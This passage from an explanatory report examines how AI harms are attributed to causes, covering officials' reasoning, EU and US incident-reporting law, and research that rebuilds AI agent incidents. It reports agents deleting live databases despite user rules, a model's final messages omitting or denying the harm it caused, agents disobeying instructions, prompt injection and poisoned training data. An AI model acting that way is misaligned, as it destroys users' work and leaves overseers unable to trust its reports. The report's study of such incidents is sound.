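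This argument is a good reason to be less confident about distant effects, but it doesn't show that they are small. Suppose an effect starts with a size of 1, and each further link in the chain either halves it or increases it by half, with equal probability. After four links, its size could range from about 0.06 to about 5.1. It will have shrunk in 11 cases out of 16, so someone who looks only at what usually happens will conclude that distant effects fade. But the average size is still 1, because a few large effects offset the many small ones. The longer chain makes the outcome of any one deployment harder to predict, but it doesn't reduce the harm one should expect across many deployments.

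An effect shrinks along a causal chain if each link passes on only part of it. Four links that each halve an effect leave a sixteenth of it. But links can also amplify an effect, as the supply chain for beer shows, so whether it shrinks or grows depends on the particular links.

The sceptic has a stronger case when nobody can tell whether the distant effect is good or bad. Cheap machine translation might make wars less likely or help propagandists start them, and if these effects are equally plausible, they give nobody a reason to act. In the hospital's case, however, less checking by nurses can only make a missed patient more likely to come to harm, so only the size of the effect is uncertain.

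The size also becomes less uncertain with continued measurement, often best done at an early link in the causal chain. With 1,000 deteriorating patients a year, a rise from 2.9% to 4.3% takes injuries from between two and three a month to between three and four, a change that chance could easily hide. The change in the nurses' habits is much easier to see. If the hospital ran a monthly exercise with 50 rankings that each contained a known mistake, half of them set on a simulated busy night, the nurses would catch about 25 at launch and about 14 a year later. They may be more alert in an exercise than on a real night, so they probably catch fewer mistakes in practice, but a steady decline would be visible well before the rise in injuries became obvious.

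## How officials reason about causes, and what AI laws count as one

Legislators and regulators mostly learn about harms from companies, campaigners, victims and journalists, who often want a particular decision. Few officials ever see the underlying data, such as the monthly figures from one hospital ward, so they have to choose which account to believe. Some then write a causal test into law, and that test determines what later officials hear about.

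### Four stories about one death

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a bad situation becomes a political problem only when people come to see it as something that humans caused and could change. In her account, each group promotes the explanation of a harm that suits it, because whoever wins the argument also settles who is responsible and which remedies make sense.

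Stone sorted these explanations by whether somebody acted deliberately and whether somebody wanted the result. In an accident, neither is true. *Developing Causal Stories*, a Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter that covers her scheme, gives hurricanes and floods as examples. In a story of intent, both are true. In a story of inadvertence, which includes negligence, people acted deliberately but didn't want the result. In a mechanical story, somebody wanted a result and relied on a machine, or on people who simply follow orders, to bring it about.

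All four can be told about the patient in the hospital example who deteriorated unnoticed and died.

| Story | How somebody might tell it | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A very ill man died on an unusually busy night | Nobody | Sympathy, perhaps some compensation |
| Intent | Managers bought the software to save on staff, knowing that patients would die | The managers | Prosecution |
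| Inadvertence | The hospital never trained its nurses to question the ranking | The hospital | Training and supervision |
| Mechanism | The supplier set the software to raise few alarms, and it ranked this patient low as designed | Whoever chose the setting | Public control over such settings |

These four stories make different factual claims. The accident story is false if it implies that nobody could have prevented the death, because a second check would have. The managers' emails might show whether they knew that patients would die. The stories of inadvertence and mechanism could both be true, and a legislator who hears only one of them will regulate either hospitals or suppliers, even though the death required failures by both.

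Stone also noticed that people move a harm from one category to another. A company accused of negligence may say that nobody could have foreseen what happened, which makes it an accident. Its critics may reply that it knew the odds and took a calculated risk, which is close to intent. A supplier who knows that its software misses 10% of deteriorating patients could be accused of taking such a risk, even if it doesn't know which patients those will be.

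She thought that complex explanations, in which many people and institutions each contribute something, do badly in politics because they offer no single person to blame or thing to fix. That would help explain why harms with many joint causes get so little attention. But she based this on her reading of political disputes, and only testing officials can show whether they believe the stories they repeat.

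### Reading a table about the minimum wage

The experiment that comes closest to testing officials' causal judgment did not involve AI. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK government's Department for International Development. Some respondents saw the results of a skin cream study, while others saw the same numbers presented as a study of what happened to the incomes of the poorest 40% when some places raised their minimum wage. Everyone had to say which of two conclusions fitted the numbers.

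The table was designed to mislead readers who took a shortcut. In an invented version about hospital software, injuries fell on 220 wards that used the software and rose on 80, while on wards without it they fell on 90 and rose on 10. The software looks like a success because 220 is the largest number in the table, but injuries fell on 73% of the wards with the software and 90% of those without it. Only readers who compare the first rate with the second, which is the baseline, get the right answer.

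For the skin cream, 65% of the staff chose correctly. For the minimum wage, 45% did, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Political views account for some of the difference. The staff who most wanted incomes to be equal were 6.3 percentage points less likely than those with neutral views to read the table correctly when it showed a higher minimum wage hurting the poor. At the other extreme, the staff most in favour of income differences were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly when it showed the poor gaining. With the skin cream, these views made no difference. Still, six or seven points at the extremes can't explain a drop of 20 points overall. The minimum wage question was also more abstract, and an economist might well distrust a comparison between places that had chosen their own policies. (The drop remained when Banuri and colleagues allowed for how good each respondent thought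 the study was.)

Elected politicians do something similar. In November 2014, political scientists invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools or citizens' satisfaction with two road maintenance firms. One supplier satisfied 84% of people and the other 75%, but the figures were given as raw counts, so councillors had to work out the rates. When the suppliers had neutral names, between 73% and 77% of councillors picked the better one, whatever their views on privatization.

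When the labels were "public" and "private", the councillors' answers depended heavily on their opinions. An estimated 84% to 98% of those whose views the figures supported most strongly answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most strongly. The pattern was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes, surveyed two years later, did not differ significantly from the politicians.

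More evidence didn't help. In another experiment, councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures, all pointing the same way. When the private supplier was better, the gap between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. Most of the increase came from supporters, who got better at reading figures they liked, while opponents hardly changed. When the public supplier was better, the gap grew by about as much, but that increase could be due to chance. These results are too weak to show that evidence backfires, but an AI safety institute shouldn't expect five reports to persuade a sceptical minister much more than one would.

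### Good news and wide intervals

An official who reads a table correctly still has to decide how far to change her mind. Vivalt and Coville measured this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), with 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers in the strict sense, such as programme officers in government agencies. The others were researchers and staff of aid organizations.

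Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments to families on condition that their children go to school. They then saw results from two invented studies and spread their probabilities again. Ideally, somebody who expected an effect of μ₀ and then sees an estimate Y will now expect

μ₁ = μ₀ + k(Y − μ₀), where k = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁)

Here v₀ is the variance of her earlier belief, which measures how unsure she was, and v₁ is the variance of the new estimate. Suppose an official expects hospital software to prevent 2 injuries per 100 patients, with a v₀ of 1, and a study finds that it prevents 4. If v₁ is also 1, k is 0.5 and she should now expect 3. If the study was small and v₁ is 9, k is 0.1 and she should expect 2.2.

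Participants gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. Good news raised that weight, k, by about 0.17. When Vivalt and Coville kept only answers with a k between 0 and 1, the increase was about 0.08 and no longer statistically significant. Only 55% of answers fell in that range, so many people either moved away from the evidence or overshot it.

Participants also seemed to react too little to the width of the confidence intervals, though the evidence for this is weaker, since the effect was significant in only one of the three main tests. They did give uncertainty some weight when dividing money between programmes. Those who saw wide intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to further research. An official who ignored uncertainty would conclude from the trial with laboratory novices that AI slightly hinders novices.

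Vivalt and Coville calculated that somebody with both habits who read six typical studies would believe the programme to be about 9% more effective than the evidence warranted, with a range of likely values 31% too narrow. The policymakers' biases were not significantly stronger than the researchers', but too few policymakers took part to detect a small difference. The policymakers started with higher expectations of the programmes and were more confident in those expectations, despite knowing less of the research.

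### What these experiments leave open

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of citizens. Politicians were more inclined than citizens to continue a programme because of money already spent on it (382 politicians completed this task), and to stick with whichever option was described as the status quo. According to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, larger past costs didn't deter them.

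The wording of a risk also swayed them, as it did the development staff, 22% of whom chose a gamble over a certain outcome when the question described both as lives saved, and 65% when it described the same outcomes as deaths. A health minister might therefore judge the hospital's software differently depending on whether a briefing says it spares 11 patients in every 1,000 or misses 29. She might also keep paying for it after it had stopped helping. Neither would be a mistake about causes, so these results bear on causal judgment only indirectly.

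The skin cream and minimum wage experiment tests part of causal judgment directly, because respondents had to infer from a comparison whether a policy had helped. The Danish politicians compared suppliers without having to say why one did better. Vivalt and Coville studied how people revise a belief about the size of an effect that someone else has already estimated. None of these studies had officials explain a harm with several joint causes, or say how likely the harm would have been without each party, as lay people did for the hacked bank.

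None of these studies concerned AI, so applying them to officials who judge AI risk is an extrapolation. It is reasonable for the habit of misreading unwelcome figures, which appeared among both civil servants and politicians and in two unrelated policy areas. The strength of that habit for AI probably depends on how partisan the subject has become in a given country. Researchers could measure it inexpensively by giving officials the minimum wage table with the labels changed to places that did and didn't restrict an AI product.

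### The European test

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must report any "serious incident" to the authorities. This is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* (2024) of the Act requires a report even if the supplier has established only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

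The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) turns "leads to" into a but-for test. An incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The words "concrete form" matter when something else would have caused similar harm anyway. Suppose a patient dies because of the software's miss, but a wrong drug dose would have killed him an hour later. He still wouldn't have died in the way he did without the miss, so the supplier can't use the dose to deny causation.

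The Commission's examples of indirect causes include a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. This closely resembles the hospital example. So the supplier still has a duty to report when the harm also depended on a later human failure.

The draft then partly reverses this by limiting causation to cases where people use the system as intended or misuse it in a foreseeable way, and where the incident is not "due to" unexpected use or unexpected errors by its users. Every injury on the ward is due to both the software's miss and the nurse's failure to overrule it. If "due to" means "partly due to", a supplier could exclude any injury in which a nurse did something surprising, but if it means "entirely due to", the exclusion covers very little. On this ward the exclusion should not apply under either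 reading, because nurses fail to overrule half of all misses and a competent supplier would expect such errors. Even so, the draft gives suppliers a reason to tell Stone's story of inadvertence about the nurse, since they needn't report a death that they can pass off as a user's freak error.

If an AI system used in a hospital is a medical device or a safety component of one, as the ranking software may well be, Article 73 requires its supplier to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries come under the separate rules for medical devices.

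It is unclear whether the Commission issued final guidance on indirect causes in 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance* (2025), expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products. The duty to report may have little practical effect before then, and the Commission could still change the wording about users' errors.

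### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out its definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
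- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of that act tied the duty to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

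The causal words here are plain, such as "results in" and "causing", without the European "indirectly". The law narrows its scope mainly by listing the kinds of event that count. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The single-incident requirement is much stricter than the causal wording, since "materially contribute" is in one way looser than a but-for test: something can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway.

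Under the American laws, a model that deceives its developer can trigger a report before anyone is hurt, whereas the European law's definition requires harm that has already happened.

### Two harms under each law

In the first case, harm on the ward built up over a year as nurses came to rely on the ranking and the mix of patients changed. In the second, the harm is sudden. An AI agent built on a frontier model helps run a city's electricity network, misreads an instruction and cuts off the power for six hours. A man who depends on a ventilator at home dies when its battery runs out. In this example, the agent counts as a high-risk system in Europe.

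| | The ward gets slowly worse | The agent cuts off the power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Single deaths would pass the causal test, but probably go through medical-device rules. The worsening itself is not reportable unless it shows up as a malfunction | Reportable within 10 days, because a man died |
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable | Reportable only if the developer lost control of the model |
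| New York's RAISE Act | Not reportable | The same as in California |

The European test applies to individual events. Each death after a miss would satisfy it, including those in the first month, when the software was still reducing total injuries. But no single death marks the point when the ward became more dangerous than it would have been without the software. The Commission counts a significant drop in accuracy as an example of an incident or malfunction, so the rise in missed patients from 10% to 12% might qualify if somebody noticed it and linked it to an injury, but the nurses' growing trust in the ranking is not a malfunction.

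Under the California and New York laws, no developer would have to report this harm however many wards it affected, because the injuries don't arise from a single incident and none involves the kinds of behaviour on the list. If 500 wards had the same problem, each with 1,000 deteriorating patients a year, the year-end rate would be 4.3% instead of the 4% expected without the software. The software would then harm 1,500 more patients a year, which is 30 times the number in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

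Some harms that build up slowly are reportable in Europe. The Commission's examples of serious breaches of fundamental rights include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Such harm can accumulate over thousands of decisions by many employers or banks. It is still reportable because the law already forbids the pattern of exclusion, so nobody has to identify one decisive event.

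In the power cut case, whether the failure has to be reported under the European rules depends on luck. If the ventilator's battery had lasted another hour, nobody would have died, and the supplier would have had to ask whether the disruption was serious and irreversible. Under the draft, "irreversible" means things like infrastructure that has to be rebuilt or records that can't be restored, so six hours without electricity wouldn't count. The same failure by the same agent could then go unreported, unless it seriously damaged property or the environment.

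In California, whether the developer must report the death depends on whether there was a "loss of control". The developer would have to report it if the agent resisted attempts to switch it off. But if the agent made a mistake and engineers stopped it as soon as they noticed, a lawyer could argue that there was no loss of control.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises similar doubts. Since no death or injury was reported, the parts of the definition that require one don't apply. The part about deception might apply, depending on whether OpenAI's agents deceived OpenAI or only attacked another company, and whether a test of hacking skill counts as one "designed to" bring out deception.

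### Why a narrow test may still be right

Legislators have good reasons not to make every contributing factor reportable. The Commission defends its focus on serious incidents as a way to keep authorities from receiving many reports that call for no action. In the hospital example, if 500 wards used the software and it performed as it did at launch, 14,500 patients a year would be harmed after a miss, and each case would pass a but-for test. A regulator would receive 14,500 reports a year about software that was sparing 5,500 patients a year from harm. If the software's supplier, the nurses' employer and whoever organized the second checks each had to report their own contribution, the regulator would receive 43,500 reports a year.

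Enforcement is an even better reason. A company can obey a duty only if it can tell when the duty applies, and a court can punish a breach only if it can tell afterwards that the duty applied. Within 15 days, a company may be able to tell from log files and patients' notes whether a miss came before a death, but not whether its product is weakening nurses' skills or reducing the hiring of young people. Economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about the effect on hiring. If the law required companies to report anything that indirectly contributed to such effects, mostly the honest or nervous ones would do so.

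These arguments justify narrow rules about which events to report, but they don't show that other harms are small. An official who treats the register of serious incidents as a complete picture of AI harm will make the same mistake as the mechanics who forgot about ignition faults when these were missing from the diagram. Some events that do meet the definition will also be missing from the register. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that suppliers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, so discovery depends on the people affected. Those people may not notice either, because a patient on the ward cannot tell that injuries have become more common.

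Regulators could address slow harms by requiring reports of rates as well as individual events. A hospital could report every three months how many patients the software missed and how many of those misses nurses corrected, without having to decide what caused any particular injury. This requirement would be about as enforceable as the requirement to file a tax return. Officials could still misread the numbers, as the development staff did, so the regulator would need to specify the baseline in advance.

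For single events, one rule in Article 73 may matter more than the definition. After a serious incident, the supplier must investigate without delay, and it must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes. A supplier that corrected the ranking software right after a death might protect the next patient, but unless it had kept a copy of the old version, nobody could rerun it to see whether the miss had affected the outcome.

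## Testing a blamed cause by rebuilding the incident

Most people who read about an AI incident can't rerun the system involved. They have only a news story or a company statement that describes the damage and blames a cause. Wang and colleagues developed ROGUE-AI, a method for testing the blamed cause without the original system. They build an offline imitation of the incident and a second copy without that cause, then run AI agents in both.

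### A report as a claim with five parts

The method treats an incident report as a causal claim that could be false. For the Replit agent that deleted SaaStr's database, the first section gave three of the claim's five parts: the hazard H (tests that use the live site's database), the action a\* (running those tests) and the harm h (the loss of live records). The other two are the task T (fixing a bug in a demonstration application) and the environment E (a software project under a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system).

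The claim is that agents cause the harm more often with the hazard than without it. Wang and colleagues calculate this difference separately for each model M:

τ_M = P(h | do(H)) − P(h | do(not H))

The subscript matters, because the same report can be true of one model and false of another.

The experimenters estimate τ_M by running the model several times in each copy and taking the difference between the two harm rates. The copy without the hazard, called the matched control, keeps whatever made the action attractive. In the Replit control, for example, the agent still has good reason to run the tests, but the tests use a temporary database.

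The difference in harm between the copy with the hazard and the copy without it measures the hazard's effect only if the harm is possible in the first, impossible in the second, and the copies are otherwise identical. Wang and colleagues check this by running deliberately reckless agents in both copies and comparing the files, tools and instructions. For the result to apply to the original incident, an ordinary way of doing the task must also bring the agent to the hazard. The builders may use only facts from the report and its primary sources, and must fill any gaps with neutral defaults. A build fails if it adds a rule, a hint or pressure that the report doesn't mention.

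### From the Replit report to a result

The user had told Replit's agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent had credentials for the live database and a task that seemed to require changing it, and nobody had attacked the agent.

In the rebuilt version, a user complains that the site's search for executives is broken. According to a project file, the preview, the tests and the live site share one database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair deletes 1,206 live records. Afterwards a program inspects the database. The agent's account isn't counted because such accounts can be unreliable. Across the whole study, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

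Agents built on five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Pooled across models, these results support the report. But GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 6 of its main sessions and in 60 repeats, so the estimated effect of the shared database for that model is zero. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both stopped to ask for permission when they ran inside their makers' own coding products. Most of the deletions therefore probably came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

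The shared database and an agent that runs the tests without asking are joint causes. Few reports name the model involved, so a reader often can't tell which of these results best reflects how the original agent behaves.

### What the 89% counts

After correcting the records, Wang and colleagues judged 199 of their 253 incidents suitable for rebuilding. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each of the five models at least three times in every version. The models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the blamed cause present and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

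The low figure for the controls is partly a result of how builds are selected, because a build passes the checks only if even a reckless agent can't do the harm without the hazard. The figure is therefore not evidence that the real companies had no other ways to lose their data.

The paper's headline figure is that 89% of the replications reproduced the reported harm. It combines several outcomes.

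| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| Current models did harm, significantly more often than in the control | 32 |
| Current models did harm, but the difference was not significant | 23 |
| Current models did harm, with no finished control to compare | 2 |
| Only older or weaker models did harm, in the same build | 23 |
| A model did harm after the builders revised the replication | 16 |
| No model did harm | 12 |

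Current models did harm in 57 of the 108 original builds, or 53%. A second effort on the remaining builds reproduced the harm in 39 more. In 23 of these, an older or weaker model made the mistake, as when Llama-3.1-8B repeated a mistaken $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer. In the other 16, the builders changed the replication, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out. They made the same changes to the controls, so a change that made harm easier in general should have led to more harm there too.

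A replication counted as reproduced if any model, in any version of the build, did the damage in at least one session. The resulting 89% reproduction rate is useful for deciding whether a reported mistake is possible, but it is far too high as an estimate of how often current models will make it.

Failure to reproduce a harm doesn't rule out the blamed cause either. Fifteen sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. If a hazard led to harm in one of every 50 sessions on average, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no harm in 15 sessions (0.98¹⁵), but a company running thousands of sessions a day at that rate would see dozens of harmful sessions daily.

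### Is it the model's fault?

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. All five models did harm in 18 replications, and none did harm in 51. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and the task. If a company responds to a deleted database by switching to another developer's model but leaves the database shared, the deletion will often happen again.

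But the model's 2% share of the variance doesn't measure its share of the responsibility. If ranking software missed 10% of deteriorating patients on each of 50 hospital wards, any difference in injuries between the wards would come from the nurses and the second checks. The software would explain none of the variance, even though every injury required a miss by the software. The five models in the study are also much alike, so the model's share would probably have been larger if the main runs had included the older models.

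A small average effect can also hide large effects in particular cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm almost twice as often as GPT-5.6-luna (33% against 18%). In replications of incidents where an agent had broken an explicit instruction, neither GPT model did harm, while the other three did harm in 23% to 30% of sessions. A company worried mainly about agents disobeying instructions would have good reason to choose its model carefully.

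In a further experiment, the researchers looked for causes within single sessions. They cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, with one thing changed. They counted the changed element as a cause if harm fell by at least half and adding a neutral note didn't have the same effect. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions and several in 62 of these. An engineer who stopped at the first change that worked would have missed at least one other cause in more than half of the 118 sessions.

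The most common causes were that the task included the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had no warning of the hazard (53). A warning that named both the hazard and its consequence (for example, that the tests would delete the live records) cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. Harm still occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions with a neutral note of the same length, and in 67% to 80% with a repeat of the user's rule.

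### Accidents in practice, attacks in demonstrations

Among the suitable incidents, 62 of the 72 that did harm in the real world had no attacker, while 88 of the 89 that researchers demonstrated on commercial products had one.

The second figure, 88 out of 89, is nearly all due to selection. Security researchers who demonstrate a weakness usually play the attacker, so the figure reflects what they look for.

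It is harder to say how much selection contributes to the first figure. The owner of a deleted database notices at once and may well post about it, whereas the owner of stolen data may not notice because the original is still there. For attacks to be as common as accidents, accidents would have to be about six times as likely to become public, which is possible. The study also excluded agents whose owners used them maliciously, and it counted 10 attack campaigns from threat reports separately. Adding those 10 to the 72 would reduce the share without an attacker from 86% to 76%. So most reported harm from agents' own decisions had no attacker, but nobody knows the share for all harm.

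The rebuilt incidents provide evidence that doesn't depend on how many accidents become public. For all five models, replications without an attacker produced more harm than replications of *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent reads. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 26% and 0%. But attackers have other methods, such as malicious add-ons that the user installs. When all types of attack were included, attacks did more harm than accidents for three of the five models. Companies therefore need precautions against both accidents and attacks.

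### One control, one cause

Wang and colleagues classify each incident by the cause closest to the agent's decision, so earlier choices, such as letting an agent hold the live database's credentials, stay fixed in the rebuilt incident. Testing whether those choices mattered requires another control that changes them.

Even two controls, each removing one cause, wouldn't show how the causes combine. Suppose an agent loses the records in 50% of sessions when the tests share the live database and the agent holds the database's credentials, in 5% when only one of these is true, and never when neither is. Removing either cause lowers the rate of loss by 45 percentage points, but the two effects can't be added, as with the hospital's three repairs. To see that the causes mostly work together, the experimenters must also run the version with neither. Testing three causes this way would take eight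 versions.

The test also can't be used to discover alternative causes. If an agent could delete the records by another route, harm would remain possible in the control, and the build would fail the validity checks. The builders would therefore have to close that route before testing the blamed one.

Claude, Gemini and GPT agents found the reports, labelled them, and built and reviewed the replications. Ordinary code checked whether harm had occurred, so the harm counts are less exposed to error than the labels and replications. The two labelling models disagreed about 134 incidents, and a third model usually resolved the disagreement. One of the human researchers checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label for attacker and root cause, but with a sample this small, the error rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

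In a more worrying check, another model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing replications. The overall rate of harm was similar in the two versions, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the two versions disagreed on whether the incident had repeated. Chance could explain some of the disagreement, since each build had only about three sessions. Still, the study's averages are more reliable than its result for any single incident. In 5 of the 32 significant results, the control also differed from the incident version in ways other than the hazard. The paper is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to find further problems.

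### Following the case through the clinic

A rebuild covers the time from when the agent starts work to when a program checks the damage. At the hospital, much of what leads to harm happens outside that period, and no simulation will recreate a nurse's fatigue on a busy night. Surgeons have long examined such cases in morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues review a bad outcome without assigning personal blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the practice to clinical AI.

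The reviewers first save the system's input and output, the software version and any logs. They then classify the case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. They trace where risk entered and spread, from the patient's data through the screen and the clinician's reading of it to the hospital's controls, rather than choosing between the software and the clinician as the cause.

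In one of their examples, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate, which such patients take weekly. Her records don't include how often she takes it, and her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, which could kill her. The AI system recommends renewing the daily dose. The reviewers identify the incomplete records and the bottle as the trigger, and the system's deference to a wrong source as the mechanism. Their remedies include an automatic check on dosing frequency and a review by a pharmacist.

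Two reviewers classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped create the framework. The cases were illustrations that ended with the AI system's advice, and nobody recorded what a real doctor did with it. They therefore hardly test the framework's main appeal, that it covers the whole workflow. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs a prospective trial.

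Agreement between reviewers also can't show that a remedy would have worked. Rebuilding the incident could supply part of that evidence. Researchers could give the system the same case many times, with "weekly" added to the records in half of the runs, and compare its advice. They would still have to watch doctors use the system to learn whether a doctor would have signed the prescription.

### What the investigator can reach

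*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that an investigator's conclusions depend heavily on which evidence they can obtain. Its hypothetical example is a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction.

The model's provider can inspect the model and its training data, and traces the steering to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm has only logs, prompts and the documents the assistant consulted. It finds that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator, which can observe the assistant only from outside, can establish that the behaviour is systematic but can't tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs. The provider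 has also updated the model in the meantime.

The evidence also disappears at different speeds. The exact text the model received may be gone as soon as it answers, unless somebody logged it. Training data lasts much longer but usually stays with the provider.

An investigator's access limits which controls they can build. The provider could compare models trained with and without the suspect examples, and the firm could remove a document, but the regulator can only change the questions it asks. Each party will therefore tend to confirm the causes it can test. The provider has more access, but it also has a stake in the answer, so its report isn't more trustworthy in every respect. The confidence levels come from an invented case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun haven't yet tested their procedure on a collection of real investigations.

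### Scoring a proposed chain

When nobody can rerun anything, an investigator can at least check whether an explanation is consistent with the probabilities of its own steps. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, propose a score for this:

score = 1 − log P(all events in the chain | do(root causes)) / log P(final event)

A score of 1 means the root causes make the whole chain certain. A negative score means that, even given its root causes, the chain is less likely than the event it is supposed to explain.

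In one test, a language model was asked to explain how an imaginary man became homeless. It proposed that untreated schizophrenia made him lose his jobs, that he was then evicted, that he had no family support, and that he ended up on the streets long term. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probabilities of these four links at 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the probability of long-term homelessness in general at 0.0005. The four links multiply to 0.0044, so the explanation's score is 1 − log(0.0044)/log(0.0005), or about 0.29. The third link is the weak one, because an eviction doesn't explain why his sibling cut contact. His illness does, so the chain needs an arrow from the illness to the loss of support.

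In the hospital example, 2.9% of deteriorating patients are harmed. When the software misses a patient, the nurse also fails and the second check is absent 29% of the time, so the miss scores 1 − log(0.29)/log(0.029), or about 0.65. Making the nurse fail leads to the full chain only 4% of the time, so that failure scores 0.09. Yet both are but-for causes of every injury. The miss scores higher because misses are rarer, much as people pick abnormal events as "the" cause. The score therefore helps to test whether a causal story is coherent, but it is a bad guide to what the hospital should repair.

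Haghighat and Janzing also prove that a chain can score badly even if every link scores well by itself, and they warn that a high score doesn't show that the causal diagram is right. In their example, the probabilities came from the same language model as the explanation, so the test could expose an inconsistency but not a mistake present in both.

### Reports that somebody could test

All these methods work better with fuller reports. Wang and colleagues found that published accounts seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or what the agent had read just before the harmful step. In 11 of the 51 replications where current models didn't reproduce the incident, the report had left out a necessary detail of the product.

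Official forms differ in how they ask about causes, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The European Commission's draft form asks for "the likely cause", in the singular, and leaves definitive root causes to a later report. The OECD's framework asks whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and lists possibilities such as overreliance and human error. This wording makes it easier to report joint causes. But a company rarely knows the causes when it first files a report, so forms should also require it to keep the logs, the conversation and a record of who approved the agent's permissions. Investigators could then test causes the company hadn't thought of.

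## Mapping routes to harm before deployment

Wang and colleagues could reconstruct an incident because it had already happened and someone had attributed it to a cause. A team preparing to deploy an AI system has no incident to start from, so it has to work out the possible routes to harm and decide which ones matter. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have done this for decades, and some AI researchers want developers to adopt their methods.

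### Fault trees and event trees

An analyst builds a fault tree by picking one unwanted event and working back through everything that could cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the event, and an OR gate joins causes that could each produce it alone. In the hospital example, "patient harmed" is at the top. Below it, an OR gate joins a wrong drug dose to an AND gate, which holds the software's miss, the nurse's failure to overrule it and the missing second check.

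The analyst can then list the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has two minimal cut sets, the three failures together and the wrong dose alone. Assigning probabilities to the failures gives an estimate for the top event. If the three failures are independent, together they harm 2% of deteriorating patients. If wrong doses would harm 1%, the total is 0.02 + 0.01 − (0.02 × 0.01), or 2.98%.

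Cut sets are a good way to avoid single-cause thinking. The hospital's board can see that the software's miss isn't enough by itself, and that a perfect second check would still leave the wrong dose. But a fault tree hides whatever its author didn't think of, as the car mechanics' estimates showed in 1978. The 2% is also too low, because the tree doesn't account for nurses failing and checks going missing on the same busy nights.

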